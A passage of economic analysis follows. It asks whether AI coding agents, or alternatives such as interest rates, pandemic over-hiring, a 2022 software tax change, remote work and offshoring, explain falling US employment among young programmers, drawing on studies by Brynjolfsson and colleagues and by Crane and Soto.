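American interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Expensive borrowing makes companies less willing to fund projects that may take years to earn anything, including many software projects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation usually responds to interest rates, and the gap hardly changed. It also kept widening after rates had peaked. But their measure relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, with construction among the most sensitive occupations, so it may miss the effect on software start-ups that ran out of cheap funding.

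Crane and Soto's method handles this problem better because it compares coders with their colleagues in the same industries, and higher rates should affect everyone in an industry. They found that coders fared worse than those colleagues.

Over-hiring is a more persuasive alternative explanation. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, when companies moved much of their business online. An employer with too many staff can stop recruiting and let the number fall as people leave. This mostly hurts people looking for a first job, so it produces the same pattern as giving beginners' tasks to AI.

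Brynjolfsson and colleagues roughly separated the two effects. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. Over-hiring does not easily explain the other 17, most of which came after the end of 2022.

Crane and Soto's results also provide slight evidence of over-hiring. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 percentage points a year, or by 4.1 points when they leave out 2022 and 2023. The difference is consistent with part of the slowdown being a correction in those two years, although the shorter period also makes the estimate less certain.

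A 2022 tax change stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made employing developers more expensive in the short term. Crane and Soto's method cannot remove this effect, because the change applied to developers and not to everyone in their industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so the tax change did not create the gap across the economy. Their result does not show how much the change contributed to job losses among young programmers.

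The effects of remote work and offshoring are the hardest to separate from those of AI. A company that has learned to manage programmers who work from home may find it easier to hire programmers abroad, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues work elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

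The gap also exists in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, so offshoring can't fully explain it. But this is weak evidence about programming, which people can do from almost anywhere. American payroll data look the same whether an AI agent or a contractor in Bangalore has taken over a beginner's work.

Graduate recruitment at India's large IT-services companies could help show whether American companies are mainly moving junior work abroad or giving it to agents. These contractors work for foreign customers, often with big teams and standard procedures, so they are probably the closest surviving equivalent of the software factories of the 1970s. If the work is mainly moving abroad, they should be recruiting more graduates. If agents are mainly doing it, graduate recruitment should fall in India too, and probably faster than at companies whose beginners have more varied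 roles. Total headcount would be less useful, because a contractor can lose customers for reasons unrelated to offshoring or agents.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford economists acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much of the gap AI has caused. The combination of results is the best argument that AI caused some of it. Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work could each explain a fall in junior hiring, but none obviously explains why it is concentrated where people hand whole tasks to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations also fell by about 19 per cent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But states that adopt AI early differ in other ways, and many probably have more technology companies.

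### Role, seniority or employer?

The evidence so far suggests that seniority predicts losses better than role or type of employer. The payroll records show a large difference between young and experienced workers in the same exposed occupations, and Indeed's postings suggest a similar pattern.

The evidence on roles is weaker because it depends on job titles. Computer programmers have the worst official outlook and testers have a better one, which is the opposite of what the common claim about QA suggests. Administrators fit the claim, but cloud providers had been taking over their routine work for years before coding agents arrived. Testers may still have lost many jobs since 2024 if the drop in the Bureau's count is real.

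The clearest contrast among employers is by industry. Coder employment stopped growing after ChatGPT's release in industries with many coders, but kept growing by almost 2 per cent a year elsewhere. The coder-heavy industries include computer systems design, which is made up largely of contractors and employs about a third of all American coders. This contrast doesn't show that factory-style organisation is the cause, because computer systems design includes small specialist firms as well as huge outsourcing companies, and a bank may run its own software department like a factory. The contrast also depends on the period. Excluding 2022 and 2023, coder employment grew faster in the coder-heavy industries, at about 2 per cent a year compared with 1 per cent elsewhere, although growth there had slowed more from its earlier rate.

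Job losses have been largest among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Experienced people in those occupations have kept their jobs, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed occupations. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much people use AI to do whole tasks. The difference is about 4 points for 26- to 30-year-olds and less than 1 point for workers over 40. Some of this apparent effect of age may come from the work that companies give to beginners, since a 24-year-old and a 45-year-old with the same job title often do different tasks.
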